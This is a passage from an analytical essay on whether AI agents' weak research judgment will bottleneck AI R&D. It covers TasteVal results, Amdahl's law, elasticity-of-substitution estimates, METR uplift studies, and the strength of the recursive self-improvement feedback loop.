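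The multiplier is also hard to convert to the human scale. If the expert baseline represents a median researcher, Opus 5.5 is two standard deviations above the median, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.5, the upper end of which is beyond the top human. The baseline is probably better than the median because it uses the best attempt on each task, and that would place Opus 5.5 even higher. Yet in Epoch AI's tests, models released around the same time fell short of an ordinary employee's standard. The most likely explanation is that TasteVal supplies the problem and a clear measure of success, and that much of a top researcher's advantage lies in finding these.

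Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of this explanation by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts did not work under the same handicap. The two multipliers fell by similar proportions, so the test gives no sign that models improve more slowly when the scoring method is hidden.

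### What the models still do badly

The weak testing seen in the shadow evaluations also appears in the run records, in a milder form. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also combined several training runs into one experiment and seldom stopped one because the idea looked bad.

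More deliberation may help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it often wrote down predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, up from 1.25, while the human experts cancelled 5.4. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38 at 53% higher cost, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no gain. The AI Futures Model ties AI taste to effective compute, so it cannot directly represent a company that improves its agents' judgment by paying for them to think longer.

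None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Most adjusted a known recipe or combined published methods. The human submissions contained no new components either, so their absence doesn't show that the experts had better taste. It may mean that 40 GPU hours on a single chip leave little room for invention, and that the trend could slow once the gains from combining known methods run out.

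The ability to predict results should be one source of taste, since a researcher who can foresee an experiment's outcome needn't run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the earlier runs, given the task and the results so far. They divided each error by the typical change between successive scores in that run. Guessing that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.608, and random variation alone accounts for at least 0.211. The best models have closed about half the gap between those two figures.

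Their error has fallen by only about 0.05 a year, and the fitted curve would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030. That is much slower than a multiplier that doubles every three months, so better foresight is unlikely to explain most of the recent gains. Persistence may explain more, since 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved after 30 GPU hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

### From the measurement to a forecast

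Jaffe and Sherburn also entered their result into the AI Futures Model, using scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure general progress. Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026 imply that taste doubles roughly every 8 points on the index. On TasteVal, it has doubled every 4.6 points since December 2025. Using the faster rate raises the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88% and moves the median date of superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

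This calculation assumes that the parts of taste the test doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, improve as fast as the parts it does. Suppose instead that overall taste is a geometric mean in which choosing problems has half the weight, and that AI doesn't get any better at choosing them. Overall taste then doubles every 9.2 points, which is slower than Kokotajlo assumed. The measurement would bring the forecast forward only if experimental skill had more than about 58% of the weight. The calculation also relies on a trend that covers less than a year of releases and comes from single-GPU experiments with quick, clean scores.

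Researchers now have a trend for how well models design and interpret experiments, but not for how well they choose problems. To measure a trend in choosing problems, they would have to let people and successive models choose their own, then carry out the proposals each rejected as well as the ones each preferred. Otherwise, the study would miss any good idea that an agent rejected. The human group would also need to be large enough to estimate how well both the median and the top researcher choose, and two or three experts per task are too few for that.

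AI companies could get a rougher figure from their own records. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. If they also published the share of experiment compute that AI directs, anyone could calculate AI's research taste relative to humans'. For example, if AI directed 60% of the compute and produced 40% of the advances, its ratio of advances to compute would be 0.67 and the human ratio would be 1.5, so its taste would be 0.44 times theirs. Repeating this for each new model would give a trend, as long as the company didn't keep the hardest problems for its human researchers.

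## Whether the weakest step sets the pace

Until someone measures how fast AI is getting better at choosing problems, forecasters have to allow for the possibility that it stays poor at this while becoming excellent at the rest of research. The argument that such a weakness would hold back all of AI progress has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Research needs several steps, such as choosing a question, designing experiments, writing code and judging the results.
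2. Agents greatly speed up only some of these steps.
3. Extra work on the fast steps can't replace the slow ones.
4. The slow steps therefore set the pace.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in an essay about the shadow evaluations. They count open-ended research as a bottleneck that agents have not overcome, but say it "remains to be seen" whether it is on the critical path, meaning the steps that AI progress can't do without. They also expect there are bottlenecks that nobody has noticed because they aren't yet blocking progress. For example, few people saw the importance of energy infrastructure until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

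### Amdahl's law

Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If p is the share of the original time spent on work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents do 80 days' worth of it a hundred times as fast. That part now takes 0.8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 20.8 days and goes 4.8 times as fast. If agents can speed up only 50 days' worth, the project takes 50.5 days and goes about twice as fast. Infinitely fast agents would raise these speedups only to 5 and 2.

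Agents' failures can also lengthen the human part. If someone has to spend ten more days checking and correcting the agents' work, the project takes 30.8 days instead of 20.8, and the speed-up falls from 4.8 to 3.2. Faster agents could not shorten those ten days.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that every project needs the same amount of each step as before. If coding took almost no effort, a company might, for example, test ten versions of an idea instead of spending a week deciding which one to test.

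### How far one task can replace another

Economists represent this kind of flexibility with a constant-elasticity production function, which calculates output from several inputs and their elasticity of substitution, σ, a measure of how easily they replace each other. σ is the percentage by which a company would change the ratio of two inputs if their relative price changed by 1%. At σ = 0, the company needs the inputs in fixed proportions, like cars and steering wheels. Between 0 and 1, adding more of one input raises output, but only up to a limit set by the other. At 1 or above, output can grow without limit even if one input stays fixed.

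Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies such a function to research tasks. If AI automates a share f of the tasks and human researchers concentrate on the rest, then even unlimited AI labour can't multiply research output by more than:

(1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0 this becomes 1/(1 − f), the limit in Amdahl's law. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61 as a baseline, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model corresponds to a σ of about 0.67.

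| Share of tasks automated | Limit at σ = 0 | Limit at σ = 0.5 | Limit at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times | 62 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times | about 2,200 times |

A moderate amount of substitution turns a severe bottleneck into a mild one. But the values of σ are weakly supported, because modellers took them largely from studies of labour and capital in the wider economy. Nobody has measured how well extra coding makes up for poorly chosen research questions.

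The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort shrinks the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5, which raises the limit about elevenfold. A twofold rise would be enough to keep human tasks from slowing progress, and the limit rises at least that fast in 85% of his simulations.

But he infers the human-only share from METR's task horizons, assuming that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Like GATE's ordering of tasks, this leaves out the kind of weakness Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, because a model may be bad at deciding whether to drop a hypothesis even if the decision takes a researcher only an hour. If judgment made up 20% of the tasks and humans always had to do it, the limit would remain at 62 times for σ = 0.61, and at 5 times without substitution.

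### Labour and experiment compute

Even with every task automated, researchers would still need computing power to test their ideas. For these two inputs, the production function is:

F = [γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, E is experiment compute and L is labour, both human and AI. All three are measured relative to today, so they start at 1. The weight γ equals compute's current share of spending on the two inputs if the company divides its budget efficiently. If σ is below 1 and labour grows without limit while compute stays at 1, the labour term shrinks to zero and F approaches a ceiling of γ^(σ/(σ−1)). With σ and γ both at 0.5, the ceiling is 2, so an unlimited supply of AI researchers would only double the pace of research.

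Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, examines this objection. Epoch AI had pointed to an estimate that σ is about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With equal weights, that would cap AI software progress at about six times today's pace. Davidson considers any cap below ten implausible. He argues that with unlimited labour, researchers could optimise every part of the software, run smaller experiments, design them better and stop bad ones early. A washing-machine factory has few such options. He thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1.

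Davidson bases this range on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, not on a measurement. The range depends on the additional workers being good at designing and stopping experiments. Agents that rarely stop a bad experiment would get less out of a fixed amount of compute, so their σ could be closer to the manufacturing figure.

### What four companies' spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the behaviour of AI companies. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using so much more compute per employee that compute's share of spending rose, they were substituting compute for labour. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Compute per employee rose by 2.58%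 for every 1% rise in the price of labour relative to compute, so the estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

That calculation treats a unit of compute as equally useful however large the best models are. But as those models grow, realistic tests of new ideas may need more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured compute as the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. This gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

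The two results differ because each operation became cheaper, while training runs grew so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies shifted their spending from wages to compute. Buying many more operations as their price fell suggests that compute can replace other inputs, whereas spending a growing share of the budget on experiments as their price rose suggests that companies can't do without them.

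If σ is 2.58, compute imposes no ceiling, and whether progress speeds up depends on diminishing returns. If σ is zero, more AI labour achieves nothing without more experiments. Progress could then accelerate on fixed compute only if β in the Jones equation were negative, meaning that each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

The table shows what different values would mean. The first two columns of results give labour and compute equal weight, as Davidson does. The last column gives compute a weight of two thirds, in line with an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

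| Elasticity σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Ceiling if compute's weight is two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (near-frontier experiments) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.714 (close to manufacturing) | 3.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 0.833 (low end of Davidson's range) | 6.0 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.893 (raw compute, other prices) | 7.3 | 325 | 30 |
| 2.583 (raw compute) | 35 | none | none |

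The weight matters almost as much as σ. With a weight of two thirds, the low end of Davidson's range gives a ceiling below ten, and he calls a ceiling of ten implausible. The fourth row comes from a check in which Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the result as qualitatively similar to their main estimate, although it falls on the other side of 1.

Whitfill and Wu's data can't settle the question. They had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. But experiments are estimated to have taken about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which would be nine times as much as final training runs. The error would affect σ only if the true ratio changed over the years. The assumption also means that the number of near-frontier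 experiments never changes in the data, so the estimate near zero can reflect only changes in headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

There is some historical evidence against a σ of zero. Forethought's note points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If progress depended strictly on such experiments, it should have slowed, but it didn't. Researchers may have learned to get more out of small experiments, since a company that can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many with the same compute.

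Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings inconclusive. In a 2026 research note for METR, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming and can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

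AI companies could measure σ by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the much cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. If doubling either alone would achieve little but doubling both would achieve a lot, σ is low.

### Bad choices use up what agents can't supply

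If compute is the scarce input, poor research taste does more damage as AI labour grows. Suppose half of a company's experiments could not have changed any decision, so its useful compute is half of what it pays for. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 0.714 and the two have equal weights, research effort today is 31% lower than it would be without that waste. With a hundred times as much labour it is 46% lower, and the loss approaches 50% as labour keeps growing.

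The AI Futures Model multiplies experiment throughput by taste, so halving taste halves their product from the start. At this value of σ, that overstates the current loss from waste but is about right once AI labour is abundant.

Scarce compute can in turn make judgment worse. A researcher without spare chips can't repeat a weak test at a larger size before deciding whether to give up on an idea. The Personas agent made its decision from a weak result even though it had resources left, and it later ended the project with a nine-hour experiment on three GPUs for a new method, which failed. We can't tell from the logs how much such poor choices would set back a company with no spare chips.

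Agents also use chips that could run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. They think the share was small before the rise of coding agents, but if total compute is fixed, each further increase leaves less for experiments.

### Leaving the judgment to humans

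A company can avoid relying on agents' judgment by having people make the decisions and agents carry them out. Much of the industry has been moving this way. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company's staff went from copying short snippets from chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

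The speedup from delegating research to agents depends on how much human time each useful result takes. Suppose an expert would need 60 days to do a project alone and three days to review an agent's attempt. If every attempt is good, the expert can complete 20 times as many projects. If only one in five is good, each good result takes 15 days of reviewing, and the expert can complete only four times as many. At one in twenty, the expert gains nothing. Kirgis and colleagues designed the shadow evaluations to resemble how researchers would delegate a whole project and judge the result. Their graders needed days for each in-depth review.

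People could instead step in during a project. Someone who checked on the Personas agent after five hours could have told it to try the two methods it was about to ignore, which would have taken minutes. Since the agents' first hypotheses and engineering were good, a few corrections like this might recover much of the lost value, but the study didn't test this.

Agents may also take over some of these decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Choosing well at one point in a project is easier than recognising that the whole project should start again, so this result is consistent with the failures in the logs. But it suggests that the human share of the work will keep shrinking.

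### Working on problems that can be scored

Another way round the bottleneck is to put more effort into verifiable tasks, where agents are strongest. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), an article from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, predicted that by the end of that year agents would have a task horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Agents have also beaten human experts at some scored research problems, such as speeding up the training of small language models.

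This reply is an objection to the premise that every advance needs the slow steps. Suppose half of the annual gains in algorithmic efficiency come from scored problems, and agents make that half go ten times as fast. Total progress is then 5.5 times as fast if the two kinds of gain add up, but by Amdahl's law only 1.8 times as fast if every advance needs both kinds of work, one after the other.

Real progress probably lies between these cases. Faster code lowers the cost of training even when no one has a new idea, so some gains do add up. But large improvements on scored problems can run out, which would make the acceleration temporary. Someone also has to decide what to score. For this reason, AI as Normal Technology expects quick progress on efficiency but not explosive progress across AI as a whole. Redwood Research's article is more optimistic about full automation of AI research by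 the end of 2028, nearly doubling its probability, but only to a little under 30%.

### Making many cheap attempts

Agents with mediocre taste could also compensate by trying many ideas. If 10% of an agent's ideas are good, 22 independent attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. The labour for 22 attempts costs little, but each attempt also needs compute for experiments, and someone or something has to recognise the success. The attempts may also not be independent, since more than twenty runs on one ResearchGym task all arrived at the same method.

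Tadepalli objects to models that let quantity replace quality without limit. In such models, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The objection is strongest for open-ended work, because on a scored problem a crowd of mediocre researchers can find a good solution by luck and recognize it by its score.

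The reply works best if experiments can be very small. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs to larger ones, but that small runs may reveal little about what works at the frontier. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that progress in the first phase of training is 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. Over three years, these rates would compound to about 3.4-fold at small scale and almost 16-fold at the frontier. Many of the best ideas would therefore look unimpressive in small tests, and agents that relied on those tests would discard them. So making many attempts can replace choosing well only for ideas that show their value at small scale.

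### A forecast with the bottleneck built in

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note by Thomas Kwa, accepts much of the bottleneck argument but still forecasts rapid automation. Its model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It assumes that tasks can't substitute for one another, that AI never fully automates the work, and that superhuman research taste never speeds up progress. The median simulation reaches 99% automation of AI research in late 2032 according to the note's summary, or in mid-2032 according to its detailed results.

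In the notation used here, its main equation is:

dA/dt = [H/(1 − f)]^a × C^c × A^(1−β)

H is the number of human researchers, f is the share of tasks automated, and C is compute. People work only on the tasks that AI can't do, so the number of people available for each remaining task grows by a factor of 1/(1 − f), as in Amdahl's law. As effective compute grows, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% without reaching it.

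That curve largely determines the forecast date. Kwa assumes AI could automate between 25% and 50% of the tasks in January 2026. At the midpoints of his ranges, reaching 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. He starts with algorithmic efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that pace, it would grow two-million-fold in 5.7 years, by about September 2031. The full simulation also includes slower compute growth after 2029, ideas that become harder to find, and help from automation. Its median date is about a year later.

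Kwa calls his parameter values, including the steepness of the curve, educated guesses. In the same simple calculation, 99% automation arrives at the start of 2029 with the steepest curve in his range and in mid-2034 with the flattest. In the full model, the steepness and β affect the date most, and the date falls after 2036 only if the curve is flat and β is high.

The model leaves out superhuman research taste but includes early research taste as part of the planning involved in coding, so the ability to choose ideas improves along the same curve as everything else. Someone who expects judgment to lag behind has reason to reject that assumption, and the forecast gives no independent evidence for it.

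Labour also has a low weight in the model. At the midpoints, a is about 0.21 and c about 0.69, so multiplying the staff per remaining task by 100 speeds up research only 2.6-fold. Increasing compute 2.6-fold a year for three years speeds it up about sevenfold. The forecast depends heavily on companies continuing to buy chips, and is much less reassuring to someone who expects acceleration on fixed compute.

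Labour and compute also have a σ of 1 in this model, so neither imposes a ceiling. This assumption is more optimistic than the AI Futures Model's. METR's note argues that the difference is small because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold. With compute's weight at the midpoint of Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 3.0 at a σ of 1 and by 2.3 at the AI Futures Model's value.

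A forecaster can use the same equation to estimate how much a lasting weakness would slow research. Suppose 20% of the tasks require judgment and AI never learns to do them. The staff for each remaining task then grows by a factor of 5 instead of 100, and research goes about half as fast as it would at 99% automation. If the agents' choices also wasted half of the compute, the pace would fall by a further 38%.

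## How much better models speed up AI research

Whether agents' poor judgment will hold back AI progress depends partly on how much they speed up research despite it. Published figures for this speedup range from a few percent to a hundredfold, mainly because they measure different things. Some measure code output, which is the amount of software that people and agents write. Others measure output per researcher, which also includes the rest of a researcher's work, such as thinking up experiments and interpreting them. Others measure the pace of AI progress, which is how fast models improve and depends on computing power as well as labour. In mid-2026, engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as much code as before, its researchers thought their own output was about four times as high, and the company said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. These statements are compatible,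 but a takeoff forecast needs the pace of progress, and the other two figures are only indirect evidence of that.

### More code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also gives the baseline as 2021–2025. If that baseline is right, the rise since 2024 would be more than eightfold, because output had already begun to climb in 2025.

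Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. Some of the code also does jobs that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic did not gain four years of research from them, because it would not have had anyone spend that long on the problem.

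OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of a family of models, reports that the share of the company's research compute used to run internal coding models rose 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. Internal agents' use of tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, grew about 22-fold over the same period. Both figures measure the resources that agents use. An agent that reruns a hopeless experiment all night adds as much to them as one that makes a discovery, and OpenAI notes that they "do not measure research progress on their own".

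### More output per researcher

METR distinguishes two ways AI can increase a person's output. The gain in speed is how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, and the gain in value is how much more the person's work is worth to their team. The gain in speed tends to be larger than the gain in value, because people take on extra tasks that AI has made easier, such as building an interactive dashboard that matters little to the project.

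Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the gain in value at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may be unrepresentative. METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

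One experiment gives a reason to distrust self-reported speedups. In early 2025, METR studied experienced open-source developers working on their own projects and randomly chose, for each task, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer), although the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new developers took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). These are speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x. METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks that they expected AI to help with most. The true speedup is probably larger than measured, but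 we can't tell from this experiment by how much.

A cheaper method estimates time savings without a control group. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times. These estimates cover only tasks for which the staff chose to use Claude Code, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

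Anthropic's fourfold figure, published in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people on the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording excludes the extra, less valuable tasks, but the answers are still guesses, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticised how Anthropic's February risk report used an earlier staff survey, citing problems that included the sample size and the framing of the questions.

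### From lines of code to the pace of research

Thomas Kwa tried to connect these measures in a July 2026 note for METR. Kwa (2026) starts from the eightfold rise in code and estimates how much more research each person does:

researcher uplift = M^b

Here M is the factor by which code output has grown, and b is the share of working time researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and b is one half, each researcher produces 2.83 times as much, even if AI helps only with code.

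This formula assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1 between coding and other research work, but the answer stays between 2.75 and 2.91 for any σ from 0.5 to 2. If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will shift their time away from coding. Code output can then rise eightfold only if coding has become enormously faster, and the time this frees for other work is also valuable.

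The same data also count against the strictest form of the bottleneck argument, in which σ is 0 and code and other work must grow in fixed proportions. Even infinitely fast coding would then free only half of each researcher's time for other work. That work would double, and code output could at most double with it, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. If σ were 0.3, an eightfold rise would require Anthropic's staff to code about 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5.

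That conclusion assumes that people write code only when it is the best use of their time, and that a line of code is worth as much as before. Developers in the early 2025 experiment wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase is 4.4-fold. With that figure, a version of the model in which AI helps less with the most important code gives a researcher uplift of about 2, while Kwa's central estimate is 2.5.

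The pace of research rises less than output per researcher because it also depends on compute for experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research equals researcher uplift to the power of 0.55 if compute stays the same. An uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of 3.5. This helps explain how Anthropic's staff could report a fourfold gain while the Mythos Preview system card called the overall speed-up "well short of" a doubling. The system card also describes the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". Kirgis and colleagues found the same contrast in the shadow evaluations.

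### Faster progress at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

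Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis give 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, possibly because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. METR's overall estimate is about twice the earlier pace, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

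One guess is that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the people who made this guess are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where agents are strongest.

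Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. The company was therefore less certain than its public wording suggested.

Doubling the growth rate of capability also implies more than doubling the pace of research, because effective compute grows through chips as well as algorithms. If training compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency at first grows threefold, doubling the growth rate of capability requires algorithms to improve 3.4 times as fast as before. Kwa's figure of 1.77 would make capability grow only about 1.3 times as fast, which is closer to the estimate for all developers than to the one for Anthropic alone. Kwa's data end in June, so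 stronger models since then may explain part of the difference. Benchmark scores may also exaggerate how much Anthropic's models have improved.

### When acceleration sustains itself

A faster pace doesn't show that AI progress would keep accelerating without outside help, since AI companies have also been adding staff and chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration from the Jones equation, with research effort R in place of L. Dividing both sides of that equation by A gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

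growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Now suppose that algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, while the number of people and chips stays the same.

1. Capability rises by c%, where c is the elasticity of capability to algorithmic efficiency.
2. Research effort rises by x × c%, where x is the elasticity of research effort to capability.
3. The extra effort raises the growth rate by λ × x × c%.
4. Further ideas are now harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β%.

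Progress speeds up if the gain is larger than the loss, so λ × x × c must exceed β. Dividing by β gives the condition of Cunningham and colleagues:

(λ/β) × x × c > 1

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises if research effort rises by 1%. The whole product is the strength of the feedback loop. The AI Futures Model's condition for a taste-only singularity, m > β, is the same inequality when only research taste improves.

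A feedback loop with a strength below 1 can still speed up progress a great deal while staff and compute keep growing. At a strength of 0.6, each 1% efficiency gain made by people leads to another 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. Progress would eventually be 2.5 times as fast as without feedback. The doubling at Anthropic is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold of 1. With such a loop, the company's progress would slow down if it stopped adding people and chips.

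### Working through the numbers

When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Research staff and experiment compute have also been roughly tripling each year, so the return is about 1.

They define capability as e to the power of a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that its elasticity can be read off in index points. Across models, each doubling of training compute has added about 4.5 points, which corresponds to a c of 6.5. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

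With those values, the condition becomes 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x must be greater than about 0.15, which means research effort has to grow by more than about 15% for each point on the index. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

The estimate of x covers the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear advantage at the start of that range and, based on Anthropic's poll, a fourfold advantage at the end. The natural logarithm of 4, divided by 16, is 0.087, or about 9% per point. Multiplying this by 6.5 gives a loop strength of nearly 0.6. Research effort would have had to grow almost twelvefold over the same 16 points for the loop strength to reach 1.

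Several of these inputs could be significantly wrong. The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it describes people's output, while research effort also depends on compute. The figure for algorithmic progress may be too low, since the paper lists estimates of up to tenfold a year. The table combines these possibilities, using Greenblatt's exponent to account for fixed compute.

| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Loop strength if algorithms improve threefold a year | Loop strength if algorithms improve tenfold a year |
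|---|---|---|
| 4 times (staff poll, unadjusted) | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2.1 times (staff poll, with compute fixed) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1.8 times (eightfold code output, with compute fixed) | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The strength of the loop exceeds 1 only when the unadjusted poll is combined with the fastest algorithmic progress. That result assumes that research effort only tripled each year while algorithms improved tenfold. If effort grew faster, the return to research and the strength of the loop would be lower.

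The comparison is also slightly mismatched, because the staff in the poll were using Mythos Preview, which outscores Opus 4.8 on several of the coding and security tests that OpenAI lists. If Mythos Preview is also more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the gain per point is smaller than 9%.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a separate way to estimate x, which is to multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI models by γ, a measure of how much a more capable model is worth compared with running more copies. Older research implies a γ of 0.15 to 0.3 per index point. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half of its research budget on running models to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall just short. Nobody outside the companies knows the share. If it was 0.1% at OpenAI in January and then grew 100-fold, it is now 10%, which gives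 a loop strength of only 0.1 to 0.2.

### Whether the loop is getting stronger

The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the current value could be quite different. If research effort doubled over the first 12 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, but the gain over the last four would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues think x has been increasing. Anthropic's code output fits this view. It stayed flat for years, reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, and rose to 5.8 and then 8 times that level in the next two quarters. The people in METR's survey, however, expected growth to slow. Their median estimate of the gain in value rose 54%, from 1.3 times for March 2025 to 2 times for March 2026, but they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, a further rise of only 25%.

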